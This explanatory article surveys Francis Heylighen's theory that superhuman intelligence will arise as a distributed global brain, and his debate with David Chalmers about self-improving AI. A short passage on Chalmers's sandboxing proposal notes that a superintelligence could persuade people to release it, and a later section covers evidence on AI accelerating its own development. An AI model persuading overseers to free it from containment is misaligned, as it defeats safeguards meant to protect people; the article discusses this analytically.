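# Francis Heylighen's view of the singularity as a global brain

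## Who is Francis Heylighen, and what does he mean by a global brain?

Francis Heylighen is a Belgian cybernetician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in complex systems. He holds that intelligence far above the human level will arise in the network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the global brain. He thinks a single AI improving itself in isolation could not reach that level.

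Heylighen's argument is part of the debate about the singularity, a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. Much of that debate's vocabulary comes from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for AI above the human level and "AI++" for AI far above it. He examined a scenario in which people build AI, AI leads to AI+, and AI+, being better than its makers at designing AI, leads to AI++. Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a distributed form. He also uses "singularity" to mean a break in development past which extrapolation fails.

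### Career and institutions

Heylighen, born in 1960, received his doctorate in physics from the VUB in 1987 with a thesis on the foundations of physics and cognition. In 1990 he joined the Principia Cybernetica Project, whose members set out to develop an evolutionary philosophy together over the Internet. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his 2011 history of the field, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin founded the project, and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn joined in 1989, a year before Heylighen. The American mathematician Ben Goertzel, in his profile *Francis Heylighen*, instead counts Heylighen among three people who founded it in 1989. The project's website opened in 1993 and was for a time among the largest on the early Web. In his current VUB profile, *Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen calls the project "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

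In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, an e-mail discussion list. At first only scientists who had published serious articles on the idea could join, and there were about ten of them. Goertzel recalls that they were "not particularly chatty". Others could later join with approval. The group held its first workshop in 2001.

The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, with Heylighen as its first director. It was part of the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), an interdisciplinary research centre at the VUB. CLEA credits the institute's creation to a substantial donation from the foundation of Yuri Milner, a technology investor.

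The institute has probably stopped operating as a separate body. Heylighen still called himself its director on his older home page, last changed in June 2018, but he does not mention the post in his current profile. The latest institute activity that CLEA names is a 2015 conference in Vienna, and CLEA's *All events (since 2021)* lists nothing under the institute's name between late 2023 and September 2026. His colleague Clément Vidal does list it as an affiliation on a home page that also mentions a 2022–2023 research visit, and the World Economic Forum's *Vrije Universiteit Brussel* entry still includes it. But neither page is strong evidence that the institute is still active, since people seldom update such pages.

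The research has continued under another name. CLEA now works on the "noosphere", the sphere of thought enveloping the Earth, with money from the Kacyra Family Foundation, according to CLEA's *human energy project*. In June 2026 Heylighen was on the programme of CLEA's Noosphere Lab, a one-day public experiment in collective thinking. He has been CLEA's research director since 2024, when the centre merged with the VUB's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science, according to CLEA's *Latest events* page. He also teaches philosophy students, and the VUB research portal lists a 2026 article of his on emergence and self-organization.

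### What is literal and what is metaphor

In *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017) define the global brain as a "distributed intelligence" that arises when people and technological agents everywhere interact over the Internet. Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz, then his fellow director at the institute, edited the special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* that the article introduces. On this definition, people and computer programs are all parts of the brain, and the intelligence belongs to the whole.

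Heylighen means much of this literally. He holds that the network makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas, and that no person, organization or machine controls it. He does not see this as a problem, because he thinks the human brain has no controller either. In organism.earth's collection of his quotes, Heylighen calls the belief in a little person inside the head the "homunculus fallacy" and describes the global brain as a type of process rather than an agent.

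Heylighen introduces the word "brain" as a metaphor in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. He is less consistent about "superorganism", meaning an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. In 1995 he and the social scientist Donald Campbell concluded that humanity could not yet count as one, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) set aside whether society is strictly a superorganism and asked how far it is useful to model it as an organism. By 2011 he was again writing "not yet", but he and Lenartowicz later described people as so interdependent that they form "a single superorganism". Most of these statements are consistent if being a superorganism is a matter of degree. In 2007 he wrote that society becomes more like one as technology advances, and he compared it with sponges and slime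 moulds, whose cells can survive alone as well as together.

Heylighen argues that global society is autopoietic, and he means this as more than a useful comparison. Autopoiesis, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, is the continuous self-production by which a living system maintains itself. The chemical processes in a cell, for example, keep making the molecules on which those processes depend. In society, people use artefacts to raise and sustain more people and to make new artefacts. Only the world as a whole produces all its own components, since every country and company brings in people, goods and knowledge from outside.

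Maturana and Varela would restrict the concept to biological organisms, and their definition requires a system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane. Heylighen relaxes this requirement, replying that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust already shelter society, much as a found shell shelters a hermit crab. But a hermit crab also grows its own skin, which weakens the comparison. His stronger reply is that a boundary can be functional, since police, courts and armies sort insiders from intruders much as an immune system does.

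### Three older ideas and how he combines them

Heylighen traces the global brain to three traditions. One of them, organicism, treats society as a living system. Its main figure is the British philosopher Herbert Spencer, who observed in the late nineteenth century that societies, like bodies, grow more complex as they grow larger, while their parts come to depend on one another. Spencer did not extend the comparison to a social brain, because he thought consciousness in a society is spread through all its members. Heylighen complains that organicists overlook conflict and so tend to defend the existing order. He cites the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who told the rebellious plebeians that hands should not rise against the rest of the body.

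Encyclopedism aims at a single store of all human knowledge. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation science, designed a system of linked documents and in 1935 imagined a reader in an armchair calling up any passage on a personal screen. Heylighen objects to encyclopedism's reliance on central planning because knowledge changes too quickly, and depends too much on context, for anyone to file it under one fixed scheme.

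Emergentism is the expectation that a higher mind will emerge. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that growing complexity brings growing consciousness, and that humanity's web of communication would lead to a kind of shared super-consciousness. Heylighen sees wishful thinking in this tradition because its writers do not explain how or why the higher mind should appear. Some later writers relied on the claim that the brain has about 10 billion neurons and the world would soon have about 10 billion people. Heylighen points out that the accepted figure for neurons was by then 100 billion.

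Heylighen intends his own synthesis, "evolutionary cybernetics", to supply the missing mechanism. He keeps the idea of an integrated whole from organicism, the shared store of knowledge from encyclopedism, and the rise of a new level from emergentism. He uses evolutionary theory to explain how selfish individuals come to cooperate, and cybernetics to explain how control arises above them. People can then build and test the result on the Web.

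### The metasystem transition

The central concept comes from Turchin. A metasystem transition is the step by which separate systems become coordinated under a new, higher level of control. The origin of multicellular organisms illustrates it:

1. Similar cells live side by side, and each does everything that its own survival requires.
2. The cells begin to cooperate. This is hard to sustain, because a free rider, a cell that takes the benefits and contributes nothing, will tend to outgrow the others. Cancer cells do this inside a body.
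3. Where cooperation holds, cells specialize and do their particular jobs better.
4. Specialized cells lose other abilities and come to depend on their neighbours. Dependence and specialization then reinforce each other, and the change accelerates.
5. Mechanisms evolve that regulate the whole. Blood carries nutrients and hormones to distant tissues. Microbes can travel the same way, so white blood cells evolve to stop them.

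Heylighen finds the same sequence in human history. He and Campbell argue that conformity solves the free-rider problem. When members of a group imitate one another, the majority pressures the minority to follow its norms, and a free rider is usually alone. Groups whose norms favour cooperation then outcompete the rest. Once people can rely on cooperation, they specialize. Someone who lives near fruit trees, for example, trades fruit for meat, grows more skilled at harvesting and attracts more customers. Better transport and communication later lengthen chains of cause and effect, until a poor harvest in one country moves the stock market in another. A society this interdependent has to gather and interpret much more information, and Heylighen expects the Internet to do this work. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed ways for the Web to learn from its users.

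The analogy has a gap at the last step. Multicellular bodies competed with other bodies, so selection could favour the better organized ones, but there is only one global society. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart, once associated with Heylighen's research group, makes this point in a passage quoted in David Ronfeldt's *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* (2025). Stewart concludes that people will have to build the superorganism deliberately. Heylighen relies instead on selection inside the network. Firms and institutions must keep adapting to their suppliers and customers, and he expects this mutual adjustment to make the whole more efficient without any outside rival. This plausibly explains why supply chains improve, but it explains less well why the world should acquire common rules, since a firm can adapt well to its customers while harming everyone else. Heylighen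 says that markets neglect harms such as pollution and that governments must correct them.

### Which organs does society have?

Heylighen describes the anatomy of the superorganism by adapting a scheme from the systems theorist James Grier Miller, who listed the functions any living system must perform. The table shows some of the functions in Heylighen's version.

| Function | In an animal | In society |
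|---|---|---|
| Taking in matter and energy | eating, drinking, inhaling | mining, harvesting, pumping |
| Converting them for use | digestive system, lungs | refineries, processing plants |
| Distribution | circulatory system | transport networks |
| Removal of waste | excretion, exhaling | sewers, waste disposal, smokestacks |
| Defence | immune system | police, courts, army |
| Sensing | sense organs | reporters, researchers |
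| Memory | neural memory | libraries, schools |
| Decision | higher brain functions | government, market, voters |
| Action | nerves that activate muscles | executives |

The rows are functions, and Heylighen warns that they need not correspond to separate physical parts. An institution can perform several functions or share one with many others. The market is his main example of a shared function. Consumer demand sets the goal, and the price reflects the gap between demand and supply. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. Nobody is in charge of this loop, which regulates supply as a thermostat regulates temperature.

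Ronfeldt, an American political scientist who also writes on the noosphere, argues that theorists of the superorganism would learn more by studying society's forms of organization (tribes, hierarchies, markets and networks) than by looking for its "organs". He adds that they overemphasize hierarchy and play down competition and conflict.

Heylighen answers the charge about hierarchy in his 2007 article. He describes hierarchies flattening into networks of equals, such as when a hospital hands its cleaning to an outside firm. The firm then serves many hospitals and is subordinate to none. He also responds to the fear that a social organism must be totalitarian, arguing that a complex system works best when its parts decide for themselves how to do their jobs. Ronfeldt accepts this as a good reply.

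Ronfeldt has the stronger case on conflict. Heylighen thought the world was unlikely to split into rival superorganisms for three reasons: countries that withdraw fall behind, global communication makes preferences and standards converge, and basic values are already universal. Ronfeldt answers that by 2025 communication was plainly having no such "homogenizing effect", and that disputes over which values are universal had grown as China became more powerful. He cites no measurements, but his objection challenges one of Heylighen's forecasts. In 2007 Heylighen predicted a set of developments that included a global consensus about values and standards, and he expected most of them in the following 10 to 20 years. He said that one failed prediction would only call for more thought, but that several would be enough reason to abandon the model.

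## How could a network of people and machines become intelligent?

Heylighen proposes several mechanisms by which a network with nobody in charge could learn and solve problems, but the evidence for them is uneven. He and Bollen tried one on about 1,200 volunteers, and a researcher at the Global Brain Institute simulated a simple form of coordination. For most of the others, Heylighen relies on argument and examples.

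### A web that learns from its readers

On the early Web, a link stayed as its author had made it, however many people followed it. Connections between neurons, by contrast, strengthen with use. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tried to give hypertext the same property. They assigned a strength to every possible link between pages, showed readers the strongest links first, and let three rules change the strengths:

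- Frequency: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- Transitivity: when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

One reader who goes from A to B to C therefore changes five links.

| Link | Gain | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | frequency |
| B to C | 1 | frequency |
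| A to C | 0.5 | transitivity |
| B to A | 0.3 | symmetry |
| C to B | 0.3 | symmetry |

All links start with random strengths below 0.01, so a gain of 0.5 lifts the link from A to C above every unused link on page A. The next reader at A will probably see C in the list. If that reader clicks on it, the link's strength rises to 1.5 and overtakes that of the link from A to B, and the network now has a shortcut that no author wrote. If the shortcut is useless, readers ignore it and it moves down the list as other links gain strength.

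Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns. A volunteer saw one word above a list of ten others, clicked on the one they associated most strongly with it, and continued from there. The researchers ran the experiment twice, three months apart, with over 600 people each time. Volunteers made about ten choices each on average, or some 6,000 per run. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

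The links started out random, but most words had joined clusters of related words after about 2,500 choices. The list for "mind" at first included "table", "order" and "party". After 4,200 choices it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength through transitivity or symmetry before readers chose them directly. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were too few to prove the process was stable.

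They also found a problem they called the attractor effect. Popular words drew more and more readers, and in the first run almost every path ended in the same cluster. Words outside it had few visitors and remained poorly linked. The symmetry rule reduced the effect, because each strong link into the cluster now created a weaker link out of it.

In a follow-up paper, *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the volunteers with a simulated reader that had a fixed map of associations. They used it to train 20 networks, which correlated at 0.79 with one another and at 0.82 with the map. This shows that the rules can recover a known set of associations. The result adds little evidence about real readers, since the map came from the earlier experiments.

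These are good results for such simple rules, but the network mostly learned what its users already knew. Bollen and Heylighen did not measure whether the new links helped anyone find information faster, and single words are much easier to link than documents. They considered the objection that popularity would drown out unusual ideas, and answered that mostly specialists read specialized pages, so the links there would reflect specialist knowledge. This is plausible for obscure subjects, but the attractor effect suggests a real risk that popular ideas will crowd out others where many subjects share one network.

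In 1999 Heylighen generalized the idea to a "collective mental map", a shared external memory that anyone can read and change. It records problems, possible actions and how strongly people prefer each action. Software could build such a map from readers' paths, as in the word experiment, or by linking items that the same people tend to choose. The second method extends collaborative filtering, the technique behind many online recommendations. By about 2007 nobody had applied the link-learning rules to the whole Web, but Heylighen thought Google was doing something similar. Its PageRank algorithm rates a page by the links that lead to it, so thousands of people who add links for their own reasons together produce a ranking that helps everyone.

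### Ephemeralization and stigmergy

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen places the learning web within a wider theory of progress. He starts from ephemeralization, the designer Buckminster Fuller's word for doing ever more with less time, matter and energy. Competition drives ephemeralization because a firm or technology that achieves more with the same resources tends to displace its rivals. For example, he estimates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, while fibre-optic cables carry billions.

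Heylighen describes society as having less friction than before, so an action now affects more people, further away. Similarly, a push travels far along a row of billiard balls but stops almost at once in a row of clay balls. The lower friction at first creates more conflict, because more people get in one another's way. He argues that trial and error then reduces the conflict, since people abandon actions that others keep obstructing and repeat those that others support.

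Much of this coordination happens through stigmergy, in which the trace left by one action prompts the next. The standard example is an ant that finds food and leaves a chemical trail, which other ants follow. Those that also find food strengthen the trail, while trails that lead nowhere fade. The colony ends up with a map of good routes, although no ant planned it and the ants need not communicate directly.

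Ant trails only rank existing routes, but stigmergy can also produce something new. On Wikipedia, one person's incomplete article prompts another to correct or extend it. Most contributors to an article never meet, and good passages survive because later readers leave them alone. Heylighen concludes that this kind of collaboration needs no hierarchy, plan or direct communication. He overstates the case, since Wikipedia also relies on discussion pages, written policies and administrators who can block users who damage articles.

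The same difficulty affects his broader claim that stigmergy avoids the free-rider problem. He argues that people and the medium they share need different resources, so they do not compete and can easily benefit each other. Harmful ways of using the medium cannot last, but they could end with the collapse of a fishery or a forum as easily as with better behaviour. He gives no reason to expect behaviour to improve in time to prevent a collapse.

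### Why he expects a singularity

A better medium spreads inventions faster, and some of those inventions improve the medium. Heylighen illustrates this feedback with a model of world population by the social scientist Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows towards bT, the largest number of people that current technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on.

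A simplified case shows why the result is explosive. If population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². Technology then grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, and the end of that period is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

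The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962, but fails after that because people began having smaller families. Heylighen suggests that the growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and ability to innovate, though he concedes that this is hard to quantify. This weakens his argument, because the model closely fit population, and he does not show that human potential follows the same curve.

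Heylighen collects forecasts of the singularity that range from 2005 to about 2060, and settles on around 2040, give or take a decade or two. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated population growth to arrive at one of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026. Heylighen did not expect population to keep following that curve, and cites forecasts that it will level off by about 2100. He puts little weight on any exact year, but expects a metasystem transition, probably within his own lifetime, in which the global brain takes shape.

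Heylighen also concedes that lower friction has drawbacks. The Internet spreads information faster than people can sort it, so a valuable discovery is more likely to disappear under less relevant material than to change the world. Problems also spread more easily. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* (2017), he cites large blackouts and the 2008 financial collapse, in which failures moved through a network faster than anyone could contain them. He expects the global brain to keep this instability under control, but the need for such control does not guarantee that it will develop.

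### How problems pass from agent to agent

Ranking and editing pages are narrow tasks. Heylighen's more general account is challenge propagation, in which a problem or opportunity moves from agent to agent and each does part of the work. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, express the basic step as a reaction:

A + X → A + Y

In the reaction A + X → A + Y, A is an agent, such as a person, an organization or a program. X is the condition it meets, and Y is the condition it produces. A appears on both sides because the action does not use it up, so it works like a catalyst. X is a challenge if the agent gains more by acting on it than by leaving it alone. A tasty meal is a positive challenge, and a poisonous snake is a negative one. If Y still leaves something to do, it becomes a challenge for another agent B, which turns it into Z. The challenge propagates this way until no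 further step is worth the effort.

Heylighen and Beigi, his colleague at the institute, give the example of a client's request to an organization. John recognizes that the request, U, is a case of V, but he knows nothing more about V, so he passes it to Ann. She knows that V involves W, and that Barbara is the expert on W. Barbara sees that W leads to X, and Tom knows that the right response to X is Y. Together they can answer U with Y, although none of the four knows every step. If Ann cannot reach Barbara, the organization cannot answer, even though its members still have all the necessary knowledge. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that part of an organization's knowledge lies in the connections between its members.

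The example makes a good case that knowledge can be distributed, but it doesn't explain how a network finds the right Barbara among billions of people. Heylighen's answer is that the network learns, as in the word experiment. Each link between agents grows stronger when the receiver benefits from a challenge that arrived along it. Spam should therefore die out, since it doesn't benefit its receivers. This works only if the system can tell whether a receiver actually benefited from a message or just clicked on it.

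In 2012 Heylighen and four colleagues specified a mathematical model of the global brain based on these ideas. The large simulation was still in development, according to a summary reproduced in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019).

A smaller simulation at the institute tested coordination without the full challenge model. Busseniers (2014), in *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization*, gave each of 121 agents a shade of grey and repeatedly moved each shade halfway towards the average of its neighbours. The agents formed a hierarchy, a random network, or a network with some well-connected members but no hierarchy. Agents in the hierarchy matched their immediate neighbours best on average but differed most from the network as a whole, by an average of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 in the random network and 0.013 in the third network. The hierarchy broke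 apart after Busseniers removed only about six of its best-connected agents.

This supports Heylighen's view that agents can coordinate without a leader. But agreeing on a shade of grey is much easier than solving a problem, because any shade will do and no agent has a reason to cheat.

### Offer networks

Heylighen's most developed application of challenge propagation is an economy that can work without money. Goertzel proposed the basic idea, the offer network, in 2015. People enter what they can give and what they want in return, and software searches for exchanges that satisfy everyone.

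Suppose that Ana repairs bicycles and wants piano lessons, Ben teaches piano and wants vegetables, and Chloe grows vegetables and needs her bicycle repaired. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one has what the other wants. The software writes each offer as a rule, with the condition on the left:

- Ana: piano lesson → bicycle repair
- Ben: vegetables → piano lesson
- Chloe: bicycle repair → vegetables

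It can start with Ana's wish for piano lessons and work backwards. Ben offers piano lessons if he gets vegetables, and Chloe offers vegetables if she gets a repair. Ana offers repairs, which completes the chain, so all three can go ahead. Ana repairs Chloe's bicycle, Chloe gives Ben vegetables, and Ben teaches Ana.

*The offer network protocol* (2016) extends this to self-sustaining networks in which every need has a matching offer. Heylighen hopes such networks could also recycle waste by treating it as a free offer and searching for someone who can use it. He imagines adding "mobilization systems", which would use reputation and game-like interfaces to encourage people to make new offers for unmet needs.

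Heylighen calls the offer network "little more than a promising idea". Software can match offers only if people describe them precisely. Without money to make up differences in value, Ana, Ben and Chloe would have to agree how many vegetables a piano lesson is worth, and if one of them dropped out, the other two would get nothing they wanted in return. Heylighen suggests that gifts could fill the gaps and that a reputation score could discourage free riders.

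Heylighen objects to money partly because the rich find it easier to get richer, but the reputation score in his system may bring back the same problem. People with a high reputation are more likely to get what they ask for, and their ratings of others count for more. They could use that influence to protect their position.

Goertzel's organization SingularityNET developed the idea further. Its *Offer Network* (2018) describes a software project that grew out of a 2015 workshop at the VUB. The project aimed to produce a proof of concept, which is still far from the universal system Heylighen has in mind.

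### Why he calls the result a mind

Heylighen and Beigi argue that such a network has a mind in more than a figurative sense. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. A system's desires correspond to its attractors, the states it moves towards and does not leave by itself. Society senses its situation, draws on stored knowledge and acts to keep itself going, so it has a mind by this definition. But the definition is very broad. Heylighen and Beigi are willing to say that a ball rolling downhill "desires" to reach the bottom, and that a stone "feels" gravity. Having a mind in this sense is no evidence of high intelligence, so the case for a superintelligent network has to rest on what the network can do.

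### Do people and machines do better together?

Heylighen's theory predicts that a well-organized combination of people and machines will outperform its parts. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

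In these experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, perhaps because people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Most of the experiments studied one person using one system, so they provide less evidence about large networks.

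Nikolas Zöller and colleagues came closer to Heylighen's idea in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). For 2,133 written medical cases, they combined over 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses by physicians with lists from five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. Mixing helped because physicians and models made different mistakes, so one often supplied a diagnosis that the other had missed.

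The physicians and models answered the cases separately, and software merged their answers, much as Heylighen's collective mental maps average many people's preferences. The result is good evidence that a mixed group can beat its best member, at least on written cases with known answers. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model would leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

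## Why does he think a self-improving AI cannot outgrow humanity on its own?

Heylighen thinks that an AI working only on itself would soon stop improving, because most of what makes a system intelligent comes from outside it. He argued this in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, his 2012 reply to Chalmers, and again in August 2026. Recent evidence suggests that AI can do more to improve AI than he thinks, although the systems studied have never worked alone.

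### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the idea as three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
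3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The premises assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system could stop them.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, so a better version should follow. The third depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49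 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Programming ability is enough if better programmers can write even better ones, and if programming ability correlates with other abilities people care about, such as doing science.

As a safety measure, Chalmers also proposed that developers first create AI inside a simulated world, where they can study it before giving it access to the real one. He called a perfectly "leakproof" simulation unattainable, since even observing the AI lets some information out, and a superintelligence in contact with people could persuade them to release it. He still recommended simulation for early systems. The computer running the simulation would limit how far they could improve, which he thought might not be a bad thing.

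Heylighen's title refers to this proposal and to an old philosophical thought experiment in which a brain lives in a vat and receives all its sensations from a computer. But Chalmers's three premises do not mention confinement, so an objection to the vat does not refute them unless it also applies to an AI outside the vat.

### Intelligence and values need a world

Heylighen starts from embodied and situated cognition, the view that intelligence depends on a body's continuous interaction with its surroundings. A person crossing a busy street, for example, looks, moves, looks again and adjusts instead of planning every step in advance. Most of the information they need comes from the street as they cross. An AI in a simulation can learn about the world only from what its programmers put there.

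He also argues that such an AI would lack values, which it would need to tell a better version of itself from a worse one. Programmers could not write values into it, and it could not develop them in isolation. Heylighen explains why at greater length in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). People have too many values to list, depend on context to apply them, and are unaware of most of them. Living things acquired their values through natural selection, which eliminated organisms that made bad choices too often.

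In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that if intelligence requires a body and culture, developers can provide both. They could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a physical and cultural environment along with the brain. He found the point about values "intriguing", but Heylighen's only reason for it was that values require a rich environment, so the point is no obstacle to an AI that has one.

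This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot reach or pass the human level, though it concedes that an isolated brain may not be enough. It also adds time, since Chalmers allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment in his rough timetable for emulating a brain.

Language models acquire values more easily, by learning to predict text. Heylighen now says that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that this helps them focus on what is relevant. His 2012 claim that values come from contact with a rich world still holds, but a lack of values no longer explains why these systems should stop improving. He continues to deny that they have goals of their own.

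### Does self-improvement level off?

Heylighen's most general argument is mathematical. A system that works only on itself repeatedly applies some process to its own output, and such a sequence can converge. If you start from 100 and keep taking square roots, you get 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and the numbers approach 1. The same happens from any positive starting number, so 1 is called an attractor. Heylighen expects an isolated AI to converge in a similar way.

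His more practical example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it rewrites itself, the first pass might make it 2 times faster. The second pass has less waste to remove, so it adds a speedup of only 1.3 times, and the third only 1.1. The three passes together make it 2.86 times faster, and further passes add little.

Whether a sequence converges depends on the function, however, as the table shows.

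| Repeated step | Values after 100 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the square root | 10; 3.16; 1.78; 1.33 | approaches 1 |
| Add 10% | 110; 121; 133.1; 146.4 | grows without limit |
| Square | 10⁴; 10⁸; 10¹⁶; 10³² | grows without limit, ever faster |

The mathematics does not show which row self-improvement resembles. The supercompiler is a poor guide because it can only remove waste from a program, without changing what the program does. A researcher, by contrast, can discard the old method. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping", where a designer sees a promising kind of system that is quite different from the present one and builds it directly, instead of improving the present one step by step.

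Convergence also doesn't determine how high the limit is, so an AI whose gains level off could still end up far better than it started. Suppose the numbers in Heylighen's first example are the factors by which successive versions improve. The first new version is then 100 times better than the original, the next is 10 times better than that, and so on, and the total improvement approaches a factor of 10,000. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains start at 10%, 5% and 2.5% and keep halving, so the total gain is only about 21%.

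The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar objection to the intelligence explosion, pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument counts a system as the next generation only if it exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount. Logically, this also answers Heylighen's point about square roots, because gains that shrink towards nothing eventually fall below any fixed amount. But defining the next generation this way does not guarantee that anyone can build it, as Chalmers recognized. That depends on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it.

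Chalmers himself offers little support for the thesis. He observes that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs "nothing of importance". Heylighen could answer that Turing relied on earlier generations of mathematicians, and that building the machines took teams of engineers.

### His case in 2026

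In 2012 Heylighen saw "little or no spectacular progress" in stand-alone AI. He now calls recent progress spectacular, but argues that a self-improving AI would face diminishing returns. In his 2026 paper he accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding, chess and proving theorems. He expects it to help less with predicting societies, markets or the weather, because there isn't enough reliable information about them. For example, an AI might find rough patterns in crime statistics, but could not predict who will commit which crime and when.

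He adds that language models improved quickly because they could absorb knowledge that billions of people had taken millennia to produce. Most of that knowledge is now in the models, so further training on it should bring smaller gains. An AI can rewrite its own code to run faster, but like getting a faster processor, this wouldn't teach it anything new about the world. New knowledge requires experiments and instruments, and Heylighen thinks people supported by AI are best placed to do that work.

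The point about data is serious, but the crime example proves less than it seems to. If an event is unpredictable, people can't predict it either, and an AI could still be far better than people at predicting other events. Heylighen relies here on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to have only a limited advantage over human experts at many practical tasks.

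His concession about coding also matters because programming is Chalmers's example of an ability that could amplify itself. The dispute is then about whether other abilities would improve as a result. Chalmers had listed this as a possible obstacle and called it a "substantive open question".

### Evidence from AI research

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or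 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reviewed public models and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

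So far, AI development does not look like Heylighen's supercompiler. The gains could still shrink later, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which he expects computing power to help. The AI also did not work alone. If it caused 80% of a doubling in speed, and the contributions simply add up, it accounts for 40% of current progress, while the company's staff, computing power and other inputs account for 60%.

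*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of research, the choice of experiments. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The researchers compared how much computing each model needed to match the score of the best of at least two human experts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

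This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such speed-up when they measured progress by the models' final scores. They also chose the research problems themselves, so the results do not show whether a model can find a problem worth working on.

Heylighen cites a less favourable study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but drew weak conclusions from small or artificial datasets. The original authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both runs ended with more than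 half the budget unspent.

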